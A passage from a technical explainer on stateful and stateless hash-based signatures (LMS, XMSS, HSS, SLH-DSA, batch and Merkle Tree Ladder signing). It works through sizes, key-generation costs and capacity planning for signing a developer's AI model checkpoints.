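- **The two calculations differ somewhere between T and K2.** At some node, the forger's input and the developer's input are different but give the same hash. The forger has found a second preimage.
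- **K2 is the same, but the chain ends are different.** Two different sets of ends hash to K2, which is a second preimage again.
- **The chain ends are the same, but the digest is one that leaf 2 never signed.** Some digit is lower than the one that the developer signed, so the forger must have found a value below the revealed position on that chain. This takes a preimage. If leaf 2 has not signed anything yet, the forger has no chain values to start from.
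- **The digest is the same, but the manifest is different.** The forger has found a second manifest with the signed manifest's digest.

*Spinel* gives the standard result that trees of this type are secure if the hash function resists collisions and the one-time scheme is secure. Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages, so a scheme that depends only on second-preimage resistance can use shorter hashes. The schemes that NIST approves achieve this by changing what goes into each hash.

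The manifest's hash is the most exposed because outsiders may influence what the developer signs. In the approved schemes, the signer mixes an unpredictable value, the randomiser, into this hash and includes the randomiser in the signature. A supplier cannot prepare two manifests with the same digest without knowing the randomiser in advance. However, the randomiser doesn't protect the file digests inside the manifest, which the developer computed earlier with plain SHA-256. A supplier with two colliding weight files could still swap one for the other, so the file digests should stay at 256 bits even if the signature uses a shorter hash.

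The schemes also put a different prefix in front of the input of every hash. In the scheme that McGrew and colleagues describe, the prefix includes a random 16-byte identifier for the tree, the leaf number, the chain number and the position on the chain. An attacker can therefore test each hashed guess against only one place in one tree, whereas without prefixes they could compare it with billions of published chain values and benefit from a match with any of them.

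McGrew and colleagues cite a proof by Fluhrer that, with a 256-bit hash, an attacker who computes up to 2^120 hashes has a probability below 2^−129 of forging a signature. The proof treats the inner step of SHA-256 as a random function, so it shows that the construction adds no weakness of its own but can't rule out an undiscovered flaw in SHA-256.

### LMS and XMSS

The scheme has two standard forms: the Leighton-Micali Signature scheme (LMS), which McGrew and colleagues specify, and the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme (XMSS), which has the same structure but a more complicated hash step. NIST approves both for the US government, using SHA-256 or SHAKE256 (a member of the SHA-3 family) with an output of 192 or 256 bits. The 192-bit version of SHA-256 drops the last 64 bits of the ordinary hash.

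| | LMS | XMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Tree heights | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 10, 16, 20 |
| Signatures per root key | 32 to 33,554,432 | 1,024 to 1,048,576 |
| Positions per chain | 2, 4, 16 or 256 | 16 |
| Signature at height 20, 256-bit hash | 1,772 bytes (256 positions) or 2,828 bytes (16 positions) | 2,820 bytes |
| Signature at height 20, 192-bit hash | 1,140 bytes (256 positions) or 1,740 bytes (16 positions) | 1,732 bytes |

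LMS and XMSS define w differently. In LMS, w is the number of bits per chain, and in XMSS it is the number of positions per chain, so w = 4 in LMS corresponds to w = 16 in XMSS. Copying a value of w from one specification to the other will configure the wrong scheme.

XMSS also combines each hash input with a bitmask, a pseudorandom string that changes from hash to hash. McGrew and colleagues, who specify the rival scheme LMS, say this makes XMSS about four times slower. Independent measurements also found XMSS slower at the same chain length. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2025) reports verification times on an x86 processor, averaged over 1,000 runs per setting. At height 20 with SHA-256 and 16-position chains, LMS took 0.71 million processor cycles and XMSS took 4.63 million. LMS with 256-position chains took 6.82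 million, or about 2.3 milliseconds at 3 GHz. Height made little difference, since each extra level adds only one hash to verification. Hashing the 1 TB checkpoint takes seconds at best, so a user won't notice any of these times.

LMS suits the running example better. It offers tree heights of 15 and 25 and the shortest signatures, and the extra computation for its longest chains is mainly in key generation, which happens once.

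### One seed for a million keys

With a 192-bit hash and w = 8, each one-time key has 26 secrets of 24 bytes. For a tree of height 20, with 1,048,576 leaves, the secrets would fill 654 MB, too much for most devices that guard keys. The signer stores a single random seed instead and derives each secret when it is needed:

secret i of leaf q = H(I, q, i, 255, SEED)

I is the tree's identifier, and the number 255 keeps this use of the hash separate from its use in the chains, where the position counter never reaches that value. NIST requires this method for LMS, with one seed for the whole tree. The signing key shrinks to 24 secret bytes, the identifier and the next leaf number. The 48-byte public key consists of the 24-byte top of the tree, the 16-byte identifier and two 4-byte parameter codes.

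XMSS derives its secrets in a similar way, but its SEED is public and its secret value is called S_XMSS. An engineer who publishes the SEED of an LMS key because the XMSS documentation lists SEED as public reveals every signing key in the tree.

Destroying each one-time key after use also doesn't help if a thief copies the seed, because the thief can derive every key again, including those of leaves that signed years ago. A signer could protect the used keys by computing each leaf's seed from the previous one and then erasing the old seed. This would provide forward security, but NIST requires a single seed for each LMS tree, which rules it out. The developer therefore has to protect the seed for as long as anyone trusts the root key, even after the last leaf is used.

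### How long a signature is

An LMS signature has four parts: three 4-byte numbers (the leaf number and two codes for the parameters), the randomiser of n bytes, p chain values of n bytes, and h path hashes of m bytes. The formula is

length = 12 + n(p + 1) + m·h.

With a 192-bit hash, n and m are both 24. With w = 8, the digest takes 24 chains and the checksum takes two, so p = 26. This gives

length = 12 + 24 × 27 + 24h = 660 + 24h bytes,

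or 900 bytes at height 10 and 1,140 bytes at height 20. Fluhrer and Dang (2025), in *Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures*, list 1,144 bytes for height 20, because they count a 4-byte field for the number of tree levels that precedes the signature in the standard format. Other figures also circulate. Corvaglia (2025), in *Evaluating the Secure Boot Implementations using Quantum-Proof Signature Algorithms*, reproduces a comparison table that gives 1,112 bytes for a height-20 LMS signature, which doesn't agree with the formula.

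Signatures on all 1,000 releases take 0.9 MB with a tree of height 10. Signatures on a million training checkpoints take 1.14 GB with a tree of height 20, about a billionth of the space the checkpoints fill. With a 256-bit hash, the million signatures would take 1.77 GB, so this developer has little reason to choose the shorter hash to save space on signatures.

The 192-bit hash still leaves a wide margin against preimage attacks. An ordinary computer needs about 2^192 attempts to find a preimage. A quantum computer could in theory do it in about 2^96 steps, but the steps have to run one after another. Fluhrer and Dang calculate that an attacker willing to wait for 2^64 steps, more than 50 years at a tenth of a nanosecond each, would need 2^64 quantum computers. The shorter hash mainly weakens protection against a dishonest signer. The developer knows the randomiser, so it could make one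 signature that is valid for two different manifests with about 2^96 hash computations, compared with 2^128 for a 256-bit hash. The 256-bit hash is therefore better for users who worry that the developer might give one model to the public and another to an inspector under the same signature.

### How long key generation takes

The root key depends on every leaf, so the developer has to compute every one-time public key before publishing the root key. With a 192-bit hash and w = 8, each one-time public key takes 26 × 255 + 1 = 6,631 hashes. A tree of height 20 therefore takes 1,048,576 × 6,631, or about seven billion hashes. Deriving the secrets from the seed and hashing the tree itself add less than half a percent to that total.

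Romansky and colleagues didn't time key generation, but McGrew and colleagues did, on a 3.3 GHz Xeon server processor with several threads, a 256-bit hash and w = 8. The last column scales their times by the smaller number of hashes that the 192-bit version needs:

| Height | Leaves | Hashes, 256-bit | Measured time | Hashes, 192-bit | Estimated time, 192-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 284 million | 6 seconds | 217 million | 5 seconds |
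| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9.1 billion | 3 minutes | 7.0 billion | 2.3 minutes |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 291 billion | 1.5 hours | 222 billion | 1.1 hours |

The measured times all imply about 50 million hashes per second, so the hash count predicts the time well. That processor lacked the SHA-256 instructions of newer ones. Two other sources give times of a similar order of magnitude. *DSig* (2024), a paper on fast signatures for data centres, reports that modern hash functions can process a short input in under 100 nanoseconds. At that speed, one core would finish seven billion hashes in less than 12 minutes. wolfSSL's report on its own software, *wolfCrypt implementations of LMS/HSS and XMSS/XMSS^MT signatures*, gives 1.587 XMSS keys per second at height 10 on one core of a desktop processor. A height-20 tree has 1,024 times as many leaves, so it would take about 11 minutes.

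In a thesis on Java implementations, Rausch (2023) cut the time for generating an XMSS key by up to 96.4% on four cores, using vector instructions, hardware hashing and parallel work. But NIST requires the developer to generate the keys inside an HSM that never exports them, so a fast server can't do the work, and the HSM's processor may be much slower. To estimate the time for a height-20 tree, the developer should time a height-10 tree on the actual device and multiply by 1,024. Memory isn't a problem, since a program can build the tree from left to right while holding fewer than 25 hashes at any time.

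Signing needs the inclusion path, and the signer can either store the tree's nodes or recompute them. A height-20 tree has about two million nodes, which take 50 MB at 24 bytes each. They are not secret, so they can sit on an ordinary disk, and someone who tampers with them can only cause signatures to fail. If the signer stores nothing, it has to rebuild the whole tree for every signature. That takes more than two minutes, so with a new checkpoint every five minutes, the signer would be busy almost half the time. wolfSSL measured the same effect at height 10, where its normal build makes 364 XMSS signatures per second and its low-memory build makes 1.1.

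### Capacity is fixed on the first day

A tree of height h can sign 2^h times. A tree of height 10 has 1,024 leaves, only 24 more than the developer needs for 1,000 releases. That is too few, because repacked and quantised copies need their own signatures, and publishing each release in two precisions would already take 2,000 signatures. A tree of height 15 has 32,768 leaves, adds 120 bytes to each signature and takes a few more seconds to generate, so the developer has little reason to choose height 10.

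For a million training checkpoints, a tree of height 20 leaves 48,576 spare keys, or about six months of signing at 274 a day. That also covers the 1,000 releases, but the keys would run out early if the laboratory saved 5% more checkpoints than planned. Height 25 avoids this risk, but it adds 120 bytes to each signature and takes about half an hour to an hour and a half of server time, or possibly far longer in an HSM. Software support is also less certain at this size. Romansky and colleagues could not obtain verification times for three of the four height-25 settings because of problems with the library they used, so the laboratory should test the verifiers that its users will run.

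In *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication*, Herzinger, Heise et al. (2025) planned capacity for a device that signs a new short-lived certificate every four hours. They chose an XMSS tree of height 16. One leaf signs the device's own long-term certificate, and the remaining 65,535 would last almost 30 years. They expected faults and clock errors to waste some leaves, and counted on ten years of use.

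Their design also ties every leaf to a time slot, and the other devices reject a certificate whose leaf number doesn't fit the schedule. A model developer could use leaf numbers in a similar way. The number is part of the signature, and changing it makes the check fail, so if the developer signs checkpoints in order, users can read that order from the leaf numbers. A gap in the numbers may mean that a checkpoint is missing, but Cooper and colleagues warn that a fault in the signing device can also make it skip leaves. The developer can use the next leaf to sign a note that explains the gap.

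The signer must refuse to sign once it has used every leaf, since adding leaves would change the root key. A developer with a single tree therefore has to guess ten years of output and generate all the keys before the first signature. The developer can avoid this by using the leaves to sign the roots of further trees built later.

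## Certificate trees that grow as checkpoints are signed

In a certificate tree, every node has its own one-time key pair. Each node's key signs the public keys of the two nodes below it, and the keys at the bottom sign checkpoints. The public key at the top is the root key. The developer can publish it after generating only that key pair, then create the rest of the tree over ten years of signing, because a key can sign public keys created long after it was. With a hash tree, the developer would have to generate all the one-time keys first, because the top depends on every leaf.

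### Where the idea came from

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, described a tree that the signer grows while signing. They also introduced the strict standard against forgery that signature schemes still have to meet and proved that their scheme meets it if factoring large numbers is hard.

Their nodes are random values instead of one-time keys. To put the values c0 and c1 under a value r, the signer computes a tag t that satisfies

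f(c0, c1; t) = r.

Anyone can check the tag by computing f, but only the signer, who knows the prime factors of the number used to define f, can work back from r to t. The signer uses the same factors for every node in the tree and needs only the secret key and the latest signature to produce the next one. A large quantum computer could compute these factors, however.

Naor and Yung showed in 1989, in *Universal One-Way Hash Functions and their Cryptographic Applications*, how to do without this kind of secret shortcut, which cryptographers call a trapdoor. Each node holds one-time keys like Lamport's, and the signer uses a parent's keys to sign a hash of the keys that come next. The hash function needs only second-preimage resistance, because its inputs are the signer's own public keys, which an attacker cannot influence. Rompel's *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure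 Signatures* then proved that any function that is easy to compute and hard to invert is enough to build a secure signature scheme.

### Eight checkpoints under one root key

A tree of depth 3 can sign eight checkpoints, c0 to c7. The labels below follow RWTH Aachen's *Hash-based signatures*, a set of lecture notes. Each step to the left adds a 0 to the label and each step to the right adds a 1:

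```
                             K  (root key)
                  /                         \
               K0                            K1
           /        \                    /        \
        K00          K01              K10          K11
       /    \       /    \           /    \       /    \
    K000   K001  K010   K011      K100   K101  K110   K111
     |      |     |      |         |      |     |      |
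     c0     c1    c2     c3        c4     c5    c6     c7
```

Key generation produces K and nothing else. To sign the first checkpoint, c0, the developer fills in the leftmost path:

1. Generate K0 and K1, and sign both public keys together with K.
2. Generate K00 and K01, and sign both with K0.
3. Generate K000 and K001, and sign both with K00.
4. Sign the digest of c0's manifest with K000.

The finished signature contains the leaf number, the three pairs of public keys and all four one-time signatures. The developer stores the new keys and certificates, because later checkpoints reuse them. For c1, the key K001 already exists and has a certificate, so the developer makes only one new signature.

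| Checkpoint | Leaf | New key pairs | New one-time signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | 000 | 6 | 4 |
| c1 | 001 | 0 | 1 |
| c2 | 010 | 2 | 2 |
| c3 | 011 | 0 | 1 |
| c4 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| c5 | 101 | 0 | 1 |
| c6 | 110 | 2 | 2 |
| c7 | 111 | 0 | 1 |

Signing the eight checkpoints takes 15 one-time signatures. A binary tree has one fewer inner node than leaves, so the average is just under two signatures per checkpoint at any depth.

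A user who holds K and wants to check c2 reads the leaf number 010 one digit at a time:

1. Check the signature on the pair K0 and K1 with K. The first digit is 0, so continue with K0.
2. Check the signature on K00 and K01 with K0. The next digit is 1, so continue with K01.
3. Check the signature on K010 and K011 with K01. The last digit is 0, so continue with K010.
4. Check the signature on the manifest's digest with K010, then check the files against the manifest as usual.

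Each key signs only one message, so a parent signs its two children's keys together. Suppose the signer loses its record of K00 and K01, generates replacements and signs them with K0. An attacker who sees both signatures can combine the values they reveal and try new public keys of their own until those values are enough to sign one. The attacker then controls the part of the tree below K0 and can forge any of c0 to c3.

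### What the growth costs at depth 20

A million checkpoints need a tree of depth 20. With a 192-bit hash and Winternitz chains of 256 positions, a one-time signature takes 652 bytes. The verifier can compute a one-time public key from its signature, so it can work upwards from the manifest, and the developer has to supply only the sibling's 24-byte key at each level. The signature contains 21 one-time signatures, 20 sibling keys and a 4-byte leaf number:

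21 × 652 + 20 × 24 + 4 = 14,176 bytes.

A hash tree of the same height produces 1,140-byte signatures. Both kinds of signature include 480 bytes of siblings, so the difference in size comes from the certificate tree's 20 extra one-time signatures. With Lamport's one-time scheme instead of Winternitz's, a certificate tree signature would be about 345 KB.

A million signatures of 14,176 bytes take 14.2 GB, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their certificates, so an archive that stores each certificate once needs only 1.4 GB. Verification is also slower. McGrew and colleagues measured 2.6 milliseconds for checking two LMS signatures in a row, so checking 21 would take around 27 milliseconds, still far less than hashing the checkpoint takes.

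In return, the developer can publish the root key after about 6,600 hash computations instead of seven billion, and doesn't have to guess in advance how many checkpoints it will sign. Reyzin notes in *Digital Signatures* that the signer can make the tree as deep and as wide as it needs. One way is to sign a message at every node instead of only at the leaves, as in a tree that Merkle patented. If the nodes are numbered from 1 at the top, checkpoint 1,000 is on the tenth level and checkpoint 1,000,000 is on the twentieth. Signatures therefore start short and grow with the logarithm of the number of checkpoints signed.

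Independent keys also limit the damage from a theft, because the developer can erase each one after it signs. A thief who copies the signer's storage in the fifth year finds at most 20 certified keys that haven't signed anything. The thief can use them to sign false new checkpoints, but not a second version of an old one. The LMS key in the previous section doesn't give this protection, because the thief could derive every used key from its seed.

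### A chain of releases

The simplest certificate structure has no branches. The root key signs the first release together with a second public key, the second key signs the second release together with a third public key, and so on:

```
K1 signs (release 1, K2)
K2 signs (release 2, K3)
K3 signs (release 3, K4)
```

Each link needs one new key pair and one signature, and the chain can continue forever. The chain also fixes the order of the releases, and nobody can remove one from the middle without breaking it. A user who has checked every release so far already holds the next key and needs to check only one signature.

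A new user holds only K1, so to verify release 1,000 they need the signature, manifest digest and next key from every earlier link. Each link is 652 + 32 + 24 = 708 bytes, so 1,000 releases require 708 KB and take a little over a second to check. Verifying the millionth training checkpoint would require 708 MB of links and take about 22 minutes, compared with 14 KB and 27 milliseconds in the tree. If a mirror loses one signature, its users can't verify any later checkpoint.

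Chains suit verifiers who go through everything in order. Lecture notes from Stanford University use one for streamed data, where an ordinary signature protects the first packet and each packet carries the key for the next. vd Linde's *Post quantum blockchain using one time signature chains* proposes one for Bitcoin, whose software already processes the whole history, aiming for smaller signatures and faster key generation than XMSS. The scheme in Blaauwendraad's *Post quantum hash based signatures for multi chain blockchain technologies* also requires users to verify signatures in order, with none missing. Someone who downloads one model from a hub usually has no reason to fetch the rest of the signing history.

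### Hash trees that sign other hash trees

A developer can combine the two kinds of tree by making each node of the larger structure a whole hash tree of one-time keys. Each key in an upper tree is used to sign the root hash of a lower tree, so one certificate authenticates a thousand or more keys instead of two. The developer builds the upper tree at the start and each lower tree when it is needed.

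Buchmann, Dahmen and colleagues (2007), in *Merkle Signatures with Virtually Unlimited Signature Capacity*, gave this design a general form called GMSS. An earlier scheme, CMSS, had two identical layers. GMSS allows any number of layers, each with its own tree height and chain length. If layer i has height hᵢ and uses tᵢ chains, and each hash takes n bytes, the signature takes

n × [(h₁ + t₁) + (h₂ + t₂) + …] bytes

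plus the leaf number. The heights must add up to 20 to sign about a million checkpoints, however many layers there are. Splitting the tree therefore leaves the total path length unchanged and adds one set of chain values per extra layer. At the other extreme, 20 layers of height 1 are almost the same as the certificate tree above.

Buchmann and colleagues used long chains for the upper layer, which rarely signs, and short ones for the bottom layer, which signs every message. With two layers of height 20, one key could sign 2^40 messages with signatures of 1,860 bytes, using a 160-bit hash, which is shorter than NIST now allows for LMS or XMSS. They estimated that key generation would take 723 minutes on a PC of the time, mainly because the top tree had a million leaves with chains of 1,024 positions, so layers shorten key generation only if the top tree is small.

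Current standards include two designs of this type. The Hierarchical Signature System (HSS) stacks one to eight levels of LMS trees, and XMSS^MT is the multi-tree version of XMSS. *Use of the HSS and XMSS Hash-Based Signature Algorithms in Internet X.509* (Van Geest, Bashiri et al., 2024) specifies how to use both in X.509 certificates, the usual certificate format on the internet.

### One million checkpoints in two layers

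Suppose the developer uses HSS with a 192-bit hash, 256-position chains, and two levels of trees, all of height 10. Each of the root tree's 1,024 leaves can sign one lower tree, and each lower tree can sign 1,024 checkpoints, for a total of 1,048,576 checkpoints.

The developer needs only the root tree before publishing the root key. Building it takes 1,024 × 6,631, or 6.8 million, hashes. That is about 0.14 seconds at the 50 million hashes per second implied by the measurements of McGrew and colleagues. The first signature also needs a lower tree, which takes the same time to build. At 274 checkpoints a day, the developer needs a new lower tree every 3.7 days. The total over ten years is 6.6 billion hashes, about the same as for a single tree of height 20, but the work is spread over that period. On an HSM a thousand times slower than the server in those measurements, a single tree would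 take about 39 hours to build and each small tree a little over two minutes.

A signature has four parts:

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Number of lower public keys in the signature | 4 |
| Root tree's signature on the lower tree's public key | 900 |
| Lower tree's public key | 48 |
| Lower tree's signature on the manifest | 900 |
| Total | 1,852 |

With a 256-bit hash, the same calculation gives 2,964 bytes. The sizes McGrew and colleagues list for several two-level settings are 48 bytes larger than their format produces, so a developer should measure real signatures before fixing the size of any field. An XMSS^MT signature for the same shape with a 192-bit hash is 2,955 bytes, because XMSS^MT allows only chains of 16 positions.

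The developer can also change the heights. The following table compares the options for a 192-bit hash:

| Design | Hashes before the root key exists | Checkpoints it can sign | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash tree, height 20 | 7.0 billion | 1,048,576 | 1,144 bytes |
| Height 10 over 10 | 6.8 million | 1,048,576 | 1,852 bytes |
| Height 15 over 10 | 217 million | 33.6 million | 1,972 bytes |
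| Height 10 over 10 over 10 | 6.8 million | 1.07 billion | 2,800 bytes |
| Certificate tree, depth 20 | 6,631 | 1,048,576 | 14,176 bytes |

Height 15 over 10 is a better choice for this developer than 10 over 10. It adds 120 bytes to each signature and a few seconds to key generation, and the developer could save 30 times as many checkpoints as it planned. The heights chosen on the first day still limit how many checkpoints it can sign.

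The signer can prepare much of each signature before the checkpoint exists. The root tree never changes, so the signer can store all its hashes in about 49 KB. All 1,024 checkpoints under a lower tree share that tree's public key and the root tree's signature on it. The signer can build the next lower tree while the current one is in use, and GMSS spreads this work evenly across signatures. While using lower tree 5, the signer also computes a small part of tree 6's certificate and one leaf of tree 7 with each new signature. In the running example, that adds about 7,000 hashes per checkpoint.

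To verify a checkpoint, the user checks the root tree's signature on the lower public key, then uses that key to check the signature on the manifest. A user who has checked a lower key can save it and skip the first step for other checkpoints signed with that key's tree. The root key includes the number of levels, and the verifier must reject any signature with a different number. Otherwise, an attacker could trick the developer into signing a file that is really the attacker's public key, present that key as an extra level, and sign anything with it.

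The signer still has to record which leaves it has used in both trees. If it restores an old backup and signs a different lower tree with a root leaf it has already used, an attacker can forge a certificate for a tree of their own. This does more damage than reusing a leaf in a lower tree, because the attacker's tree can sign 1,024 false checkpoints.

### Removing the signer's memory

Signers have known since the 1980s how to avoid keeping such a record. Goldwasser and colleagues credit the first step to Leonid Levin, who suggested computing the tree's random values from a secret function instead of storing them. In a certificate tree, the signer can derive the key pair at every node from one secret and the node's label, much as an LMS signer derives its keys from a seed. The signer can then delete the tree and recompute any part of it later. The signer always uses K0 to sign the same two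 keys, so repeating that signature reveals nothing new. RWTH Aachen adds that the one-time signing procedure must not use fresh randomness, because with a random value mixed into the hash, the signer would use K0 to sign two different digests.

The signer still needs a counter to avoid using a leaf twice. Oded Goldreich proposed picking the leaf at random instead, an improvement that Goldwasser and colleagues also describe. This works only if the tree is so large that two checkpoints almost never get the same leaf. With q signatures and N leaves, the probability of a repeat is about q²/(2N) when that value is small. In a tree with 2^20 leaves, the first repeat would come after about 1,280 signatures on average, or less than five days of checkpoints.

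The tree needs 2^167 leaves to keep the chance of reusing a leaf across 2^20 signatures below 2^−128. A certificate tree that deep would produce signatures of about 114 KB. Supporting 2^64 signatures would take 2^255 leaves. The signer can handle trees this large because it computes only the path it needs, but users would have to download and check every certificate on the path.

The tree can be much smaller if leaves can occasionally repeat. A few-time signature scheme allows this because its keys remain safe after signing a small number of messages.

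### How SLH-DSA works

NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies SLH-DSA, which combines these steps and is based on the SPHINCS+ scheme. The signing key contains one secret seed for all the one-time and few-time keys and another secret for choosing the randomiser. In the parameter set with the shortest signatures, the public key is 32 bytes and the signing key is 64 bytes. That set has seven layers of hash trees, each of height 9, so the bottom layer has 2^63 leaves. Each leaf signs one few-time public key.

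Key generation builds only the top tree, which has 512 leaves. The signer then signs a manifest as follows:

1. Compute a randomiser from the manifest and the second secret, and hash it together with the public key and the manifest.
2. Use part of the result to select one of the 2^63 few-time keys.
3. Derive that key from the seed and use it to sign the rest of the result.
4. Derive the hash tree above it, sign the few-time public key with the right one-time key, and add the inclusion path.
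5. Sign the top of that tree with a key from the tree above, and repeat until the path reaches the top layer.

The verifier repeats the hash in step 1 to find which leaf the signature must use, so a forger cannot pick a convenient one. It then computes the few-time public key from the signature and uses that key to compute the top of each tree in turn. It accepts the signature if the top of the last tree matches the root in the public key.

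The signer doesn't store any of the lower trees, so it rebuilds seven small trees for each signature. That takes about 2.2 million hash computations, or roughly 0.2 seconds on one core at 100 nanoseconds each. A developer with a new checkpoint every five minutes would hardly notice the delay, but each signature takes hundreds of times the work of an LMS signature from a stored tree.

The few-time scheme is FORS ("forest of random subsets"). In this parameter set, one FORS key consists of 14 small hash trees, each built over 4,096 secrets. The signer splits the 168-bit input into 14 numbers of 12 bits, one per tree. Each number selects one secret in its tree, and the signer reveals that secret with its inclusion path. The public key is a hash of the 14 tree roots.

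To forge a signature, an attacker needs a manifest whose 14 numbers all select secrets that the signer has already revealed. After one signature, each number has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching, so a random manifest works with probability 2^−168. The probability rises to about 2^−154 after two signatures under the same key and about 2^−126 after eight. By contrast, two signatures from one Winternitz key can be enough for a practical forgery.

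### Why the tree has 2^63 leaves

The competition that produced SLH-DSA set a target of 2^64 signatures per key pair. With 2^63 few-time keys, each signs twice on average at that limit, although some sign ten times or more. Averaged over all the few-time keys, a forger's chance per attempt is still below 2^−133, which meets the goal of 128-bit security. Security would decline gradually beyond the limit. At 2^70 signatures, each few-time key would have signed about 128 times on average, and the forger's chance per attempt would rise to around 2^−70. NIST's parameter sets have between 2^63 and 2^68 few-time keys, in 7 to 22 layers.

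This developer will not come near the limit. The chance that any two of its million checkpoints share a few-time key is about 1 in 18 million, and sharing would not enable a forgery. For a million signatures, a tree of 2^20 leaves with the same FORS settings would give a forger a chance of about 2^−140 per attempt. That tree would need only two layers of height 10, which would shrink signatures from 7,856 bytes to about 4,400. The standard has no parameter set that small, so the developer must use larger signatures than it needs. It also cannot assemble its own version from standard parts, because NIST does not approve the component schemes for use alone, and the XMSS inside SLH-DSA differs from standalone XMSS, so a verifier for one will reject signatures from the other.

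As with LMS, a thief who copies the seed can sign false versions of old checkpoints. SLH-DSA's leaf numbers also look random, so users can't tell the checkpoints' order from them and have to rely on the training steps and parent digests in the manifests.

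## Signing many checkpoints with one signature

Every method so far makes at least one new signature for each checkpoint. A developer can instead sign a whole group at once. A batch signature is one signature on the top of a hash tree whose leaves are many artifacts, in this case the checkpoints' manifests. The tree holds finished manifests instead of one-time keys, so any signature scheme can sign the top. The developer works in three steps:

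1. Put the manifests in a fixed order and hash each one into a leaf.
2. Build the tree and sign its top, together with the number of leaves and a label that marks the message as a batch. The label stops anyone from passing off the top as some other message under the same key.
3. Ship each checkpoint with its manifest, leaf number, inclusion path and the shared signature.

The user follows the path from the manifest to the top, checks the signature on that value and then checks the files as usual.

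Each path takes 320 bytes (10 hashes) in a batch of 1,000 checkpoints and 640 bytes (20 hashes) in a batch of a million. The table adds a signature from ML-DSA-44, a NIST scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which takes 2,420 bytes:

| | 1,000 checkpoints | 1,000,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Path and signature for one checkpoint | 2,740 bytes | 3,060 bytes |
| Archive with a separate signature for each | 2.4 MB | 2.4 GB |
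| Archive with one signature and every path | 0.32 MB | 640 MB |
| Archive with one signature and the leaves only | 34 KB | 32 MB |

The last row is enough, because anyone who has the leaves can rebuild the paths. Someone who downloads a single checkpoint saves nothing, since they need both the full signature and a path.

Using the signing key less often is a bigger benefit than saving storage. With one batch a day, the developer makes about 3,650 signatures in ten years instead of a million. It can keep the key offline between signatures and have a person approve each use. An LMS tree of height 15 would last almost 90 years at that rate.

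Because one signature covers every leaf, an intruder who adds a false manifest to the batch before it closes gets a valid signature on it. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a proposed format for website certificates, defines the signature on a tree as a statement that the signer issued every entry in it. The signing machine should therefore rebuild the tree from the manifests and compare the manifests with the developer's own records, because it can't check them from the top hash alone.

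A path also contains the hash of a neighbouring leaf, which may belong to an unreleased checkpoint. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but someone with a leaked file could use it to confirm that the file is genuine. The developer can prevent this by hashing a random value into each leaf and releasing that value only with the leaf's checkpoint.

### The wait for a batch to close

The developer can't sign a batch until the last checkpoint is in it. At 274 checkpoints a day, a batch of 1,000 takes more than three and a half days to fill. A batch of a million takes the whole ten years, and users couldn't verify any of the checkpoints until then.

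Closing the batch on a schedule limits the wait. With a daily batch, a checkpoint waits 12 hours on average and 24 at most. That may be acceptable for training checkpoints if the developer records each digest on a separate machine as soon as it saves the files. A release can't wait a day, so the developer can sign it individually right away and also add it to the next batch. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) describes a similar arrangement coming soon to websites, in which a "slow" certificate is ready immediately and a "fast" one typically follows a couple of hours later.

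### One tree that keeps growing

The developer can also keep a single tree for all ten years, add new leaves on the right and sign the top at intervals. Benjamin and colleagues use a standard rule for trees whose size isn't a power of two. The left side takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the number of leaves, the right side takes the remainder, and the same rule applies again inside the right side. With 13 leaves, numbered 0 to 12, the upper part of the tree looks like this:

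```
                    T13
              /            \
          [0–7]            [8–12]
         /     \           /     \
     [0–3]    [4–7]    [8–11]    h12
```

The label [0–7] stands for the hash of the complete subtree over leaves 0 to 7. When the developer adds leaf 13, the new top is

T14 = H([0–7], H([8–11], H(h12, h13))).

The hash of a complete subtree never changes. A checkpoint from the first year can keep its original path and the original signature on the top hash, however large the tree becomes.

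In a tree of a million leaves, the path from a leaf to the root can be 20 hashes long. Benjamin and colleagues shorten these paths by also signing the subtrees that cover only the newest leaves. Two subtrees are always enough to cover a run of consecutive leaves, so each of a day's 274 checkpoints would need at most nine hashes.

A single tree also makes it easier to replace a signature scheme. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* now assumes that well-resourced states may be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. A developer with a million separate signatures under such a system would have to make a million new ones, while a developer with one tree would only have to sign the current top with a new scheme and compute new paths from the stored leaves. The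 developer has to do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, or users won't know which tops are genuine.

### Merkle Tree Ladder mode

Users who check many checkpoints would still download a new signature every time the tree grows. In *Merkle Tree Ladder Mode*, Fregly, Harvey and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for them to reuse one signature for longer. The signer signs a ladder, which is the list of complete subtrees that together cover all the leaves so far. For 13 leaves, the ladder has three rungs, [0–7], [8–11] and h12, because 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. A ladder over 1,000 checkpoints has six rungs, and one over a million has seven, which take up 224 bytes.

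The user downloads the signed ladder once. After that, each checkpoint needs only a path up to its rung. Fregly and colleagues call this path a condensed signature. For a million checkpoints, the longest path has 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. Rungs never change, so a ladder from last month still works for every checkpoint it covers, and the user needs a new one only for newer checkpoints. A path that the developer computes today for an old checkpoint passes through the old rung, and the user can stop hashing there.

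Signing many checkpoints with one signature saves the most data when signatures are large. IETF's *Merkle Tree Ladder (MTL) Mode Signatures* (2024) uses SPHINCS+, the basis of SLH-DSA, as its example. If each signature is 7,856 bytes, a researcher who checks all 1,707 checkpoints of a suite like Olmicro would download 13.4 MB of signatures. With a ladder, the researcher would need one signature, a few rungs and at most ten hashes per checkpoint, about 0.55 MB in total. However, users would need verification software that few of them have. The specification is also still a draft, whereas browser makers and certificate authorities are preparing to deploy another design based on Merkle trees.

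### Merkle Tree Certificates

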